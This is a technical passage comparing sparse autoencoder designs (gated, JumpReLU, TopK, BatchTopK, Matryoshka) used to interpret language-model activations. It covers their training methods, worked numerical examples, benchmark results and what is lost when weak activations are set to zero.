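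Gated SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered on GELU-1L and at every site in Pythia-2.8B. In Gemma-7B, they did better at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites. The paper's headline claim is that gated SAEs need about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. Pairs of SAEs with nearly equal loss recovered bear this out:

| Model and site | Loss recovered | Standard SAE: L0 | Gated SAE: L0 |
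|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 97.1% | 27.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-7B, attention output, layer 20 | 86% | 32.6 | 14.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention output, layer 4 | 91% | 62.1 | 24.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output, layer 16 | 73% | 29.0 | 16.1 |

At layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, the two SAEs have similar but limited fidelity, as each raises the language model's loss from 2.54 to 3.03.

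Some of the larger gaps probably have another cause. At layer 27 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, a gated SAE with an L0 of 25.9 recovered 85% of the loss, while a standard SAE with an L0 of 27.6 recovered 47%. But only 1.7% of the standard SAE's latents were ever active, compared with 32% of the gated SAE's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents died unpredictably from run to run, so a difference this large may mostly reflect a bad training run.

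Human raters also judged whether the latents were interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, with "yes" scored as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "no" as 0. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). The advantage was 0.40 on MLP outputs and close to zero at the other two sites. The raters looked mainly at the inputs that activated each latent most strongly, so the study is a weak test of whether a latent's low values mean anything. It does suggest that the better reconstructions didn't make the latents less interpretable.

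Three further experiments on GELU-1L changed one part of the method at a time:

- **Unfreezing the decoder in the third loss term** made the trade-off worse.
- **Removing the scale eʳ**, so that the two paths could differ only in their biases, made it slightly worse.
- **Untying the two weight matrices** gave no improvement and a slight decline, even though the encoder became more flexible.

The first result supports shielding the atoms from the penalty, but freezing the decoder isn't the only way to get good results. In later work, the same group penalized each latent's value multiplied by the length of its atom, which removed the need to fix the atoms' lengths. With this penalty, they got a similar trade-off with an unfrozen decoder and no longer needed to reset dead latents during training.

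Better magnitudes explain only a small part of the gated SAE's advantage, as the rescaling test in the previous section showed.

### JumpReLU SAEs and the L0 penalty

If a tied gated encoder is a JumpReLU, one could train the threshold directly and drop the extra loss term. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, do this. Their SAE has the standard encoder and decoder, with a JumpReLU in place of the ReLU and a separate positive threshold θ for each latent. The loss is

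‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

An active latent adds λ to this loss whatever its value, so the penalty doesn't shrink it. For a single unit atom and a feature of strength g, leaving the latent off adds an error of g² to the loss, while turning it on adds a penalty of λ. The best threshold is therefore √λ, and every feature above it keeps its full strength. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5, as in the table at the start of this section.

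The L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds. Reconstruction error alone trains the encoder's weights and the decoder, much as in a TopK SAE, which keeps the K largest pre-activations for each input and needs no sparsity penalty.

But the loss has no ordinary gradient for θ, for the same reason that ProLU's bias had none. Moving θ from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the loss only if a pre-activation lies between those values, so gradient descent would leave the threshold unchanged.

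The average loss over all possible inputs is different, because there are always some inputs close to the threshold. Raising θ slightly turns the latent off for those inputs. Each of them saves λ, but its squared error changes. Let r be what is left of x after subtracting the contributions of all the other active latents, and let d be the latent's atom. Turning off a latent whose value is θ increases the squared error by

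I = ‖r‖² − ‖r − θd‖² = 2θ(r·d) − θ²

The slope of the average loss is then

(average of I at the threshold − λ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at θ, meaning how often they fall very close to it. The slope is negative, and θ should rise, if activating the latent on inputs at the threshold reduces the reconstruction error by less than λ, while θ should fall if the reduction is larger than λ.

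### Estimating the gradient from nearby inputs

The slope depends on inputs exactly at the threshold, and a batch will almost never contain one. *Jumping Ahead* uses those within a small window instead. During the backward pass, when training computes gradients, it replaces the missing derivatives with these:

- derivative of the JumpReLU with respect to θ: −θ/ε inside the window, 0 outside
- derivative of the active-latent count with respect to θ: −1/ε inside the window, 0 outside

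The window is centred on θ and has width ε, called the bandwidth. This is a straight-through estimator, like the one ProLU uses, but here it has a statistical justification. Averaged over a batch, it estimates the true slope by kernel density estimation, a standard way of estimating how common a value is by counting the samples near it.

A small example shows the estimator at work. Take one unit atom, a threshold of 0.5, λ = 0.3 and a bandwidth of 0.2, so that the window runs from 0.4 to 0.6. In a batch of ten inputs, two have pre-activations in the window, at 0.45 and 0.55, and the other eight contribute nothing. Each input in the window contributes 2θ d·(x − x̂) − λ:

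- At 0.45, the latent is off and the error along d is 0.45. The contribution is 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15.
- At 0.55, the latent is on and there is no error. The contribution is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3.

The sum is −0.15. Dividing by the batch size and the bandwidth gives −0.075, so gradient descent raises the threshold, which is correct because the best threshold is √0.3, or about 0.55. The input at 0.45 alone would have lowered it, so the estimate needs inputs from both sides of the threshold.

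Too narrow a bandwidth makes the gradient noisy because few inputs land in the window, while too wide a bandwidth biases the estimate by including inputs far from the threshold. In the example, the true average of I at the threshold is 0.25, while the two inputs give 0.225. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1 and found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked across models and layers. In an online comment, Rajamanoharan notes that a single bandwidth can be too wide in some cases, and that adapting it during training would require a reliable method. The shape of the window matters little, since triangular and Gaussian versions gave similar results.

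### Comparison with gated and TopK SAEs

*Jumping Ahead* compares JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, at three layers and three sites per layer. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the language model's loss by less than gated SAEs did, and they matched or slightly beat TopK. They also take less compute to train than gated SAEs, which need the extra decoder pass, and TopK SAEs, which have to partly sort the pre-activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the result a mild improvement. They present results for only one model, though they say early experiments on Pythia models gave similar results.

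Five raters found latents from the three kinds of SAE about equally interpretable. In an automated test on 154 SAEs, a language model wrote an explanation for each latent and then used the explanation to predict the latent's values. Its predictions were slightly more accurate for JumpReLU latents than for gated ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation among latents of the same kind. The model made these predictions on the same text it had used to write the explanations, so the test doesn't show how well the explanations work on new text.

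JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, but each one adds at least 0.1 to L0, so 75 of them would account for at least 7.5 of the active latents on an average token. They tended to be harder to interpret than other latents, although their interpretability improved in sparser SAEs. Gated SAEs had at least as many latents active on over 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs did.

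The penalty may explain the difference. A latent that is strongly active on many tokens adds a lot to the loss under L1, but under L0 it adds no more than a weakly active latent that is on equally often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated SAEs may already be close to the best trade-off possible without very frequent latents. If so, JumpReLU would lose some of its advantage without these latents.

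It isn't clear that high-frequency latents should be removed. Anthropic concluded in an earlier comparison of gated, TopK and standard SAEs that they didn't seem pathological. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds that most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. Retraining the SAE from a different starting point produces different latents, but they span the same subspace. One would expect this if the language model has quantities that are nearly always present and can be positive or negative, because a non-negative code needs two opposite atoms to represent each one.

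In informal research notes from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty to remove these high-frequency latents. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objects that the latents could be basis directions for a dense subspace. If so, splitting them into rarer latents might raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. The evidence of stable subspaces and opposite pairs makes this objection serious for at least some of the latents.

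### Later changes to the recipe

An L0 penalty makes it hard to choose the sparsity in advance, because the final L0 depends on λ and on how easy the activations are to reconstruct. *Jumping Ahead* also gives a version with a target:

λ(‖f‖₀ / target − 1)²

Adding an active latent raises this penalty when L0 is above the target and lowers it when L0 is below, so the thresholds can move up or down. On Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAEs had L0 values close to their targets, with about the same fidelity as before.

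Training can still miss the target L0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds random noise to the pre-activations during training and aims for an L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. L0 can't drift this way in a TopK encoder, which fixes the number of active latents.

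Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how Anthropic trains its JumpReLU SAEs. Their recipe differs from the original in several ways:

- **Gradient.** The straight-through gradient reaches all of the SAE's parameters, where the original restricts it to the thresholds.
- **Penalty.** The tanh penalty from the previous section replaces L0. For a unit atom it is λ·tanh(4f), which is close to a count of active latents, since its slope at f = 1 is only about 0.1% of its slope near zero. Weakly active latents still feel some pull toward zero, so a little shrinkage can return.
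- **Dead latents.** A very small extra term penalizes latents for being below their thresholds, which pulls inactive ones back toward use.
- **Schedule.** λ starts at zero and rises steadily until the end of training. At the start, about 10,000 latents are active on each input.
- **Bandwidth.** ε is 2, with activations scaled to an average length of √n, where n is their dimension. For 2,500-dimensional activations, this is equivalent to 0.04 on the original scale, or 40 times the original bandwidth.

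Conerly and colleagues say they haven't tested all of these choices separately. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which follows their recipe, applies the dead-latent term to the pre-activation. Applying it to the latent's output would give the encoder's weights no gradient below the threshold, because the output there is always zero.

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one researcher's experience with both recipes. With the original recipe, L0 barely fell during the first billion tokens, and raising λ seemed to do nothing. Training took about 2 billion tokens, and the recipe never worked in a toy model. With Anthropic's recipe, L0 responded to λ as it does in a standard SAE, and training worked in toy models. In one toy model with a known true L0, the SAE's L0 tended to settle near that value over a range of λ.

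The post doesn't establish which change made the difference, but the wider window is a good candidate because it lets more inputs contribute to each threshold's gradient. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers some support for this. It follows the original procedure on synthetic data, with a bandwidth of 1.0 and automatic adjustment of λ, and reports good performance and few dead latents. Its data may differ in scale from language-model activations, so the bandwidths aren't directly comparable.

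Thresholds can also be hard to train outside SAEs. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tried JumpReLU in an adapter, a small added network that steers a language model through its SAE features. The thresholds began to change only at a learning rate about a thousand times too high for the adapter's other weights. With limited tuning, the JumpReLU adapter did no better than one with an L1 penalty.

Despite these difficulties, JumpReLU has become a common choice for large public collections of SAEs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used it for Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Google DeepMind (2025) used it for Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the newer SAEs combine the squared penalty on L0 with a second penalty that prevents latents from activating very often. Their training also includes a Matryoshka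 loss, which trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by themselves. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original JumpReLU method when training SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using a bandwidth of 0.001 and target L0s of 80 and 160.

### What a better threshold cannot fix

In the three-atom example, the activation is x = 1·d1 + 0.4·d2, and the encoder whose rows equal the atoms gives pre-activations of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The second feature is present, but its pre-activation is negative. A JumpReLU keeps only values above its threshold, so it cannot keep the second latent at any threshold of zero or more. For any threshold from 0 up to 0.8, the code is (0.8, 0, 0), the same as with the plain ReLU.

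Allowing a negative threshold wouldn't help. With a threshold of −0.2, the latent would output −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Adding 0.2 to the latent's bias would make it active at 0.1, but it would also be active, at 0.2, on an input with no features.

A separate magnitude path doesn't correct the strong feature either. The scale eʳ could be 1.25, which would turn 0.8 into the true value of 1, but the same latent would then output 1.25 when the first feature appears alone at strength 1. If the second latent stayed off, the scaling would also make the reconstruction of x worse, raising the squared error from 0.12 to 0.16.

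The L0 penalty doesn't cause the missing feature, because the correct code (1, 0.4, 0) minimizes the loss with no shrinkage. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 for the correct code and 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 for the encoder's code.

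## TopK and BatchTopK encoders, and how the variants compare

A TopK SAE doesn't need the sparsity penalty or the learned threshold for each latent that a JumpReLU SAE uses. It allows k active latents on every input, so researchers choose the L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Without a sparsity penalty, nothing in the training loss favors small latent values.

### Keeping the k largest pre-activations

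With x measured from the decoder's bias, a TopK SAE works as follows:

1. Multiply x by the encoder matrix W to get the pre-activations.
2. Keep the k largest and set the rest to zero, which gives the code f.
3. Reconstruct the input as Df.
4. During training, adjust W and D to reduce ‖x − Df‖², with no sparsity term.

This encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by input so that exactly k latents pass it. Some implementations also apply a ReLU after step 2 in case any of the k largest pre-activations are negative, which rarely happens in a large dictionary.

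Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the TopK design in 2013 as the k-sparse autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to large language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). On GPT-2 Small, their TopK SAEs had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU SAEs at the same L0, and about the same error as gated SAEs. When they measured the language model's loss instead, TopK did best of the four. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

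The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

TopK makes dead latents more likely, because a latent outside the top k gets no gradient from that input. A latent that never reaches the top k never improves. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. They used two remedies. They started each encoder row parallel to its atom, and they added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. AuxK takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate ê of that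 error. The training loss becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. A latent counts as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. The extra term pulls dead latents toward whatever the active ones are missing, and it adds about 10% to the computation. Only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

### Testing for shrinkage by refitting

Removing the L1 penalty should remove the shrinkage it causes. Gao and colleagues tested this on trained SAEs. For each input, they held the decoder and the encoder's choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the positive latent values that gave the lowest squared error. If an SAE shrinks its latents, this search should raise their values.

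The refit raised the values in ReLU SAEs on average. It changed the values in TopK SAEs less, with no overall tendency up or down, so TopK avoids the systematic underestimation that L1 causes. The refit still noticeably improved both the reconstructions and the language model's loss for both kinds of SAE, so TopK's values also contain errors, some too high and some too low.

Refitting the ReLU SAEs closed only part of their gap to TopK. The rest must come from which latents the encoder selects or from the atoms. Rescaling a standard SAE in the earlier test also left most of its gap to gated SAEs in place.

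### Interference that looks like shrinkage

In the three-atom example, the true code is (1, 0.4, 0) and the pre-activations are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. TopK with k = 1 returns (0.8, 0, 0). With k = 2 it also selects the second latent, but the ReLU sets its value of −0.1 to zero, so the code is the same. (Without the ReLU, the code would be (0.8, −0.1, 0), and the squared error would rise from 0.12 to 0.19.)

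Even with no penalty, the strong feature still reads 0.8 instead of 1 because it overlaps with d2. The refitting test can't detect this error while latent 2 is off.

Refitting does expose interference when the encoder selects the right latents. Suppose the second feature has a strength of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The pre-activations are then 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, and TopK with k = 2 returns (0.6, 0.3, 0). Refitting raises the two values to 1 and 0.8, so the code looks badly shrunken even though no penalty caused it. If the two atoms had an inner product of +0.5 instead of −0.5, the pre-activations would be 1.4 and 1.3, and refitting would lower both. A large dictionary contains overlaps of both signs, and their effects can cancel in an average. So an average change near zero, like the one Gao and colleagues found for TopK, is compatible with sizeable errors on individual inputs.

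*AbsTopK* (2025) helps explain why these encoders leave interference uncorrected. It shows that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each correspond to a single step of proximal gradient descent, the family of iterative methods that includes ISTA. The step matches an L0 penalty for JumpReLU and TopK, and an L1 penalty for ReLU. Because the first step starts from a code of zeros, it compares every atom with the whole of x, without subtracting the contributions of other active atoms. In the example, a second step would compare the atoms with the remainder, x − 0.8·d1 = (0, 0.346). The remainder's inner product with d2 is 0.3, so the missing feature would appear.

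### Sharing the budget across a batch

A fixed k also does not adjust to the number of active features in each input. TopK drops the weakest features when an input has more than k, and when it has fewer, TopK fills the remaining places with the next-largest pre-activations, which may reflect only interference. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and say it would be better to constrain the average number of active latents.

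Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of n inputs, they put all the pre-activations together and keep the n × k largest. Here is a batch of two inputs with k = 2:

| Input | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 |
| B | 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8 |

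Both methods keep four values. TopK drops a value of 0.6 from A and keeps one of 0.1 from B, while BatchTopK does the reverse. If the atoms are perpendicular, so that these values are the true strengths, the total squared error is 0.37 with TopK and 0.02 with BatchTopK.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act here as penalties for activating a latent. TopK sets a separate penalty for each input so that each has k active latents, while BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch.

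A code that depends on the rest of the batch would be awkward to use after training, since the same token could get different codes in different batches. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, which they set by taking the smallest positive value kept in each of many batches and averaging these minimums. In the batch above, the minimum is 0.6. The trained SAE then works as a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent, and its L0 on new text can differ from k.

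Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. On both models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and increased the language model's loss less. The number of latents active under BatchTopK ranged from one to more than 80 per token. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker at the start of each text, which carries little information.

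The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error and raised the language model's loss by less. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstruction error was lower at every k, but it raised the loss by less than JumpReLU did only at k = 16. BatchTopK's advantage over JumpReLU is mostly convenience, because it reaches a chosen average L0 without a search over penalties.

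### Choosing k

Setting k directly is useful only if one knows what value to choose. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between better reconstruction (higher L0) and a simpler code (lower L0). *Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, argues that a wrong L0 makes the SAE learn wrong atoms.

A small case adapted from one of their proofs shows why. Suppose there are two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE that can activate only one latent per input. The first feature appears alone on 40% of inputs, the second alone on 20%, and both together on 40%. With the correct atoms, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. Turning the first atom 32 degrees toward the second lowers the error to 0.15, because the turned atom reconstructs most of the pair and adds only a little error when the first feature appears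 alone. Training on reconstruction error therefore favours an atom that mixes the two features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on a toy model with five perpendicular features, one of which was correlated with the other four. An average of two features were active per input. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but gave it an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and four of its atoms each absorbed part of the feature correlated with the other four. When the correlation was negative, the atoms absorbed a negative amount of that feature.

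A larger toy model had 50 features, 11 of them active on average. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully learned them.

These results undermine the standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct features had an error of 4.88. A researcher using this comparison would therefore choose the trained SAE over the correct one.

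The right L0 is harder to find for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the atoms overlap by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between pairs. In the toy models, this overlap was lowest at or near the true L0. On single layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also best at detecting labelled concepts. For Gemma, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0 values, so the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which *Sparse but Wrong* considers too low.

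The best L0 may also differ between latents. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU SAEs detected concepts much better than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds help, since BatchTopK's shared threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

One can't easily leave the choice of k until after training. In Gao and colleagues' tests, raising k slightly above its training value reduced the squared error, but raising it further made the error much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss at 4k, with a weight of 1/8, fixed this but slightly worsened performance at the original k.

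### Results on SAEBench

If reconstruction at matched L0 can favour the wrong dictionary, comparing encoders requires other tests as well. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight metrics. One kind combines BatchTopK with the Matryoshka loss, which Gemma Scope 2 also uses. The table describes the results for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

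| Metric | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the language model still predict well from the reconstruction? | BatchTopK best below an L0 of 100; ReLU worst |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model predict from a description when a latent activates? | Lower L0 often helps |
| Sparse probing | Can a single latent detect a labelled concept? | Matryoshka best at typical L0; ReLU best overall, at an L0 above 200 |
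| Absorption | Does a general latent fail where a more specific one takes over? | Matryoshka best; ReLU worst |
| RAVEL | Can one change a city's country without changing its language? | Matryoshka best; ReLU worst |
| Spurious correlation removal | Does deleting a few latents remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier? | Matryoshka best; ReLU worst |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does deleting one concept's latents leave other concepts alone? | Matryoshka best; ReLU worst |
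| Unlearning | Does suppressing latents remove knowledge of biology and spare other subjects? | ReLU comparable to the others |

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK scored highest on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five were close together. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead found JumpReLU equal to or slightly better than TopK on Gemma 2 9B. Training length may contribute to this difference. SAEBench trained its SAEs on 500 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and thresholds can take a long time to settle under the original JumpReLU recipe.

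The variants rank differently on the other metrics than they do on reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics at L0s from 40 to 200, although they recovered less loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealing SAEs but had more absorption. Larger dictionaries recovered more loss in every variant but also increased absorption, though only slightly with the Matryoshka loss.

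The Matryoshka result helps separate the encoder's faults from the dictionary's. Matryoshka BatchTopK and plain BatchTopK use the same kind of encoder and the same rule for choosing active latents, and differ only in the training loss. Changing what the dictionary learned therefore improved these metrics more than switching between the newer activation functions. However, Matryoshka often lost its lead above an L0 of 200, and it had no advantage in removing spurious correlations on Pythia-160M.

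Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between SAEBench's metrics, which is lower than the 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* favours. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because *Sparse but Wrong* relies on concept detection, while SAEBench also includes interpretability scores that tend to be higher for sparser codes. Scores on two of SAEBench's disentanglement metrics, RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation, were highest above an L0 of 400.

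### Newer benchmarks

SAEBench can test only concepts for which someone has labels, and its sparse-probing scores fall in a narrow range. *SynthSAEBench* also reports that SAEBench's metrics vary substantially between repeated runs, which makes small gaps between encoders hard to trust. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a synthetic alternative, to compare each SAE with known features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog".

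The benchmark comparison used SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0s from 15 to 45, with five runs at each setting. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed nearly equally. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly but came closest to the true features. Their atoms had the highest mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average similarity between true and learned directions after the best one-to-one matching, and their latents were the best at detecting when a feature was present. No variant recovered the features perfectly. The Matryoshka loss suits the hierarchies built into the benchmark's data, so Matryoshka SAEs may have a smaller lead where features are less hierarchical.

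TopK still reconstructs better than ReLU in newer work. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) includes three sets of SAEs in which TopK, with 40 active latents, raised the language model's loss by about half as much as ReLU did with 44 to 59. In one set, the increase was 0.339 for TopK and 0.728 for ReLU. But between a quarter and a third of the ReLU SAEs' latents never activated during the evaluation, compared with at most an eighth of the TopK SAEs' latents. Some of the difference in loss may therefore come from these unused latents rather than the activation function.

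### Which variants researchers use now

Besides the JumpReLU collections in the previous section, the large public releases include two that use TopK with a ReLU, according to a comparison by He and colleagues. Llama Scope (2024) covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope (2026) covers every layer of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models it includes. He and colleagues chose JumpReLU for their own Qwen3 SAEs because of its slight advantage over gated and TopK SAEs and its record in Gemma Scope. They announced these SAEs in June 2026 and promised to release the weights in the following months.

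BatchTopK appears more often in research experiments. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE, with a fixed threshold after training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK on three language models, but leaves out gated and plain TopK SAEs. It sets k, or JumpReLU's target L0, to 80 and 160, as He and colleagues did. Both values are below the L0 of about 200 at which *Sparse but Wrong* found the best concept detection, though that result comes from a few layers of two smaller models.

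## What is lost when weak activations are set to zero

L1 penalties, thresholds and fixed limits on L0 all set weak pre-activations to zero. This makes the code cleaner if those values are only interference, but if some of them are real features at low strength, the SAE omits part of what the network represents. Most latents probably have both kinds, so the loss depends on how many of the removed values are real and how much the network relies on them.

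### Hits and false alarms

Choosing a threshold is a detection problem. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens. When it is absent, interference makes the latent's pre-activation vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. When it is present, the pre-activation varies around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, because the feature is sometimes strong and sometimes weak. If both distributions are normal, 100,000 tokens give these results:

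| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Share of activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84% | 2.3% | 841 | 2,252 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 0.13% | 691 | 134 | 84% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 removes 2,118 false alarms and 150 real instances. Those 150 are only about 7% of the values removed, but they are 15% of the feature's instances. Losing them adds little to the reconstruction error because the error depends on squared strengths. If the pre-activation equals the feature's strength, the 150 instances hold only about 5% of the feature's total squared strength.

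Rare features lose a larger share of their instances. In this example, an activation of 0.33 is as likely to be real as false. For a feature ten times rarer, the equivalent value is 0.39, and a threshold there would miss nearly half of the feature's instances.

For sparse encoders in general, *Information-Theoretic Threshold Design for Sparse Event Encoding in Learning Systems* (2026) proposes using the highest threshold that still keeps a chosen share of the available information about an input's class. Here, knowing whether the latent is active gives the most information about whether the feature is present when the threshold is near 0.29. A threshold of 0.35 keeps over 90% of that information but misses 40% of the feature's instances.

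A threshold that suits the training data may not suit other text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a similar Gaussian calculation to show that L0 can rise when activations become more variable, even if their directions stay the same. If the standard deviation of the interference rose from 0.1 to 0.12, a threshold of 0.3 would produce about 615 false alarms instead of 134.

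### How specific weak activations are

Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script that shows the pattern this model predicts. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When the latent is barely active, 25% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 98% when its value is above 5. A weak activation is therefore unreliable evidence of Arabic, but 25% is still almost 200 times the base rate.

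Bricken and colleagues also divided the activation range of latents and neurons into 11 equal intervals. A blinded annotator scored 412 of these intervals, and stronger activations fit the interpretations better. Weaker ones may fit less well because of interference, or because a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the feature's true direction, which would make its weak values inconsistent.

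*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, had a language model rate how well about 1,000 activations for each of four latents fitted the latent's proposed meaning. Strong activations all fitted closely. Weak ones fitted more loosely, and the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Weak activations might reflect how central an example is or how confident the network is, and removing them would then discard graded information. The study also reports that rounding weak activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. But the example above shows that the error can stay low even if many of the removed values are real.

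Later studies sample the whole activation range more systematically. *DECODE* (2026) sorts a latent's activating examples into four levels of strength and takes five from each. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports accuracy separately by strength. In its test, an evaluator sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent at a similar strength, and has to find the one that doesn't activate it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

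Paulo and Belrose tried this themselves on 56 latents from TopK SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest examples. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% at every activation level.

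These studies score only activations that passed the SAE's own cutoff. They suggest that the weak activations among these contain some signal, but they don't measure the values that the encoder set to zero.

### What the discarded part contains

When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, only a small increase helped. This suggests that some pre-activations just below the cutoff are useful and that those further below it are mostly interference.

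The weakest active latents may also add little to the reconstruction. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies an SAE with an L0 of 87.3 on a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the right name. The SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, and the 50 strongest latents on each input explained nearly as much.

Individually negligible values can matter together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an idealized activation with one stable component and some variation spread evenly over many perpendicular atoms. Suppose there are 100 such atoms and the variation has an average squared length of 1. Its coefficient on each atom then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a threshold of 0.3 keeps less than 2% of the squared length. The SAE would capture the stable component and miss almost all of the variation.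 Nobody has established how much of a real model's activity has this form.

A weak feature can also matter to the model's output. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied SAEs trained on activations that contained two causally relevant names, the subject and the indirect object of a sentence. The SAEs learned latents for individual indirect objects but for few subjects, whose features were slightly weaker. Subtracting part of the indirect-object features from the activations led the SAEs to learn more subject latents. Lowering a threshold after training wouldn't fix this problem, because the SAEs hadn't learned latents for most of the weaker features.

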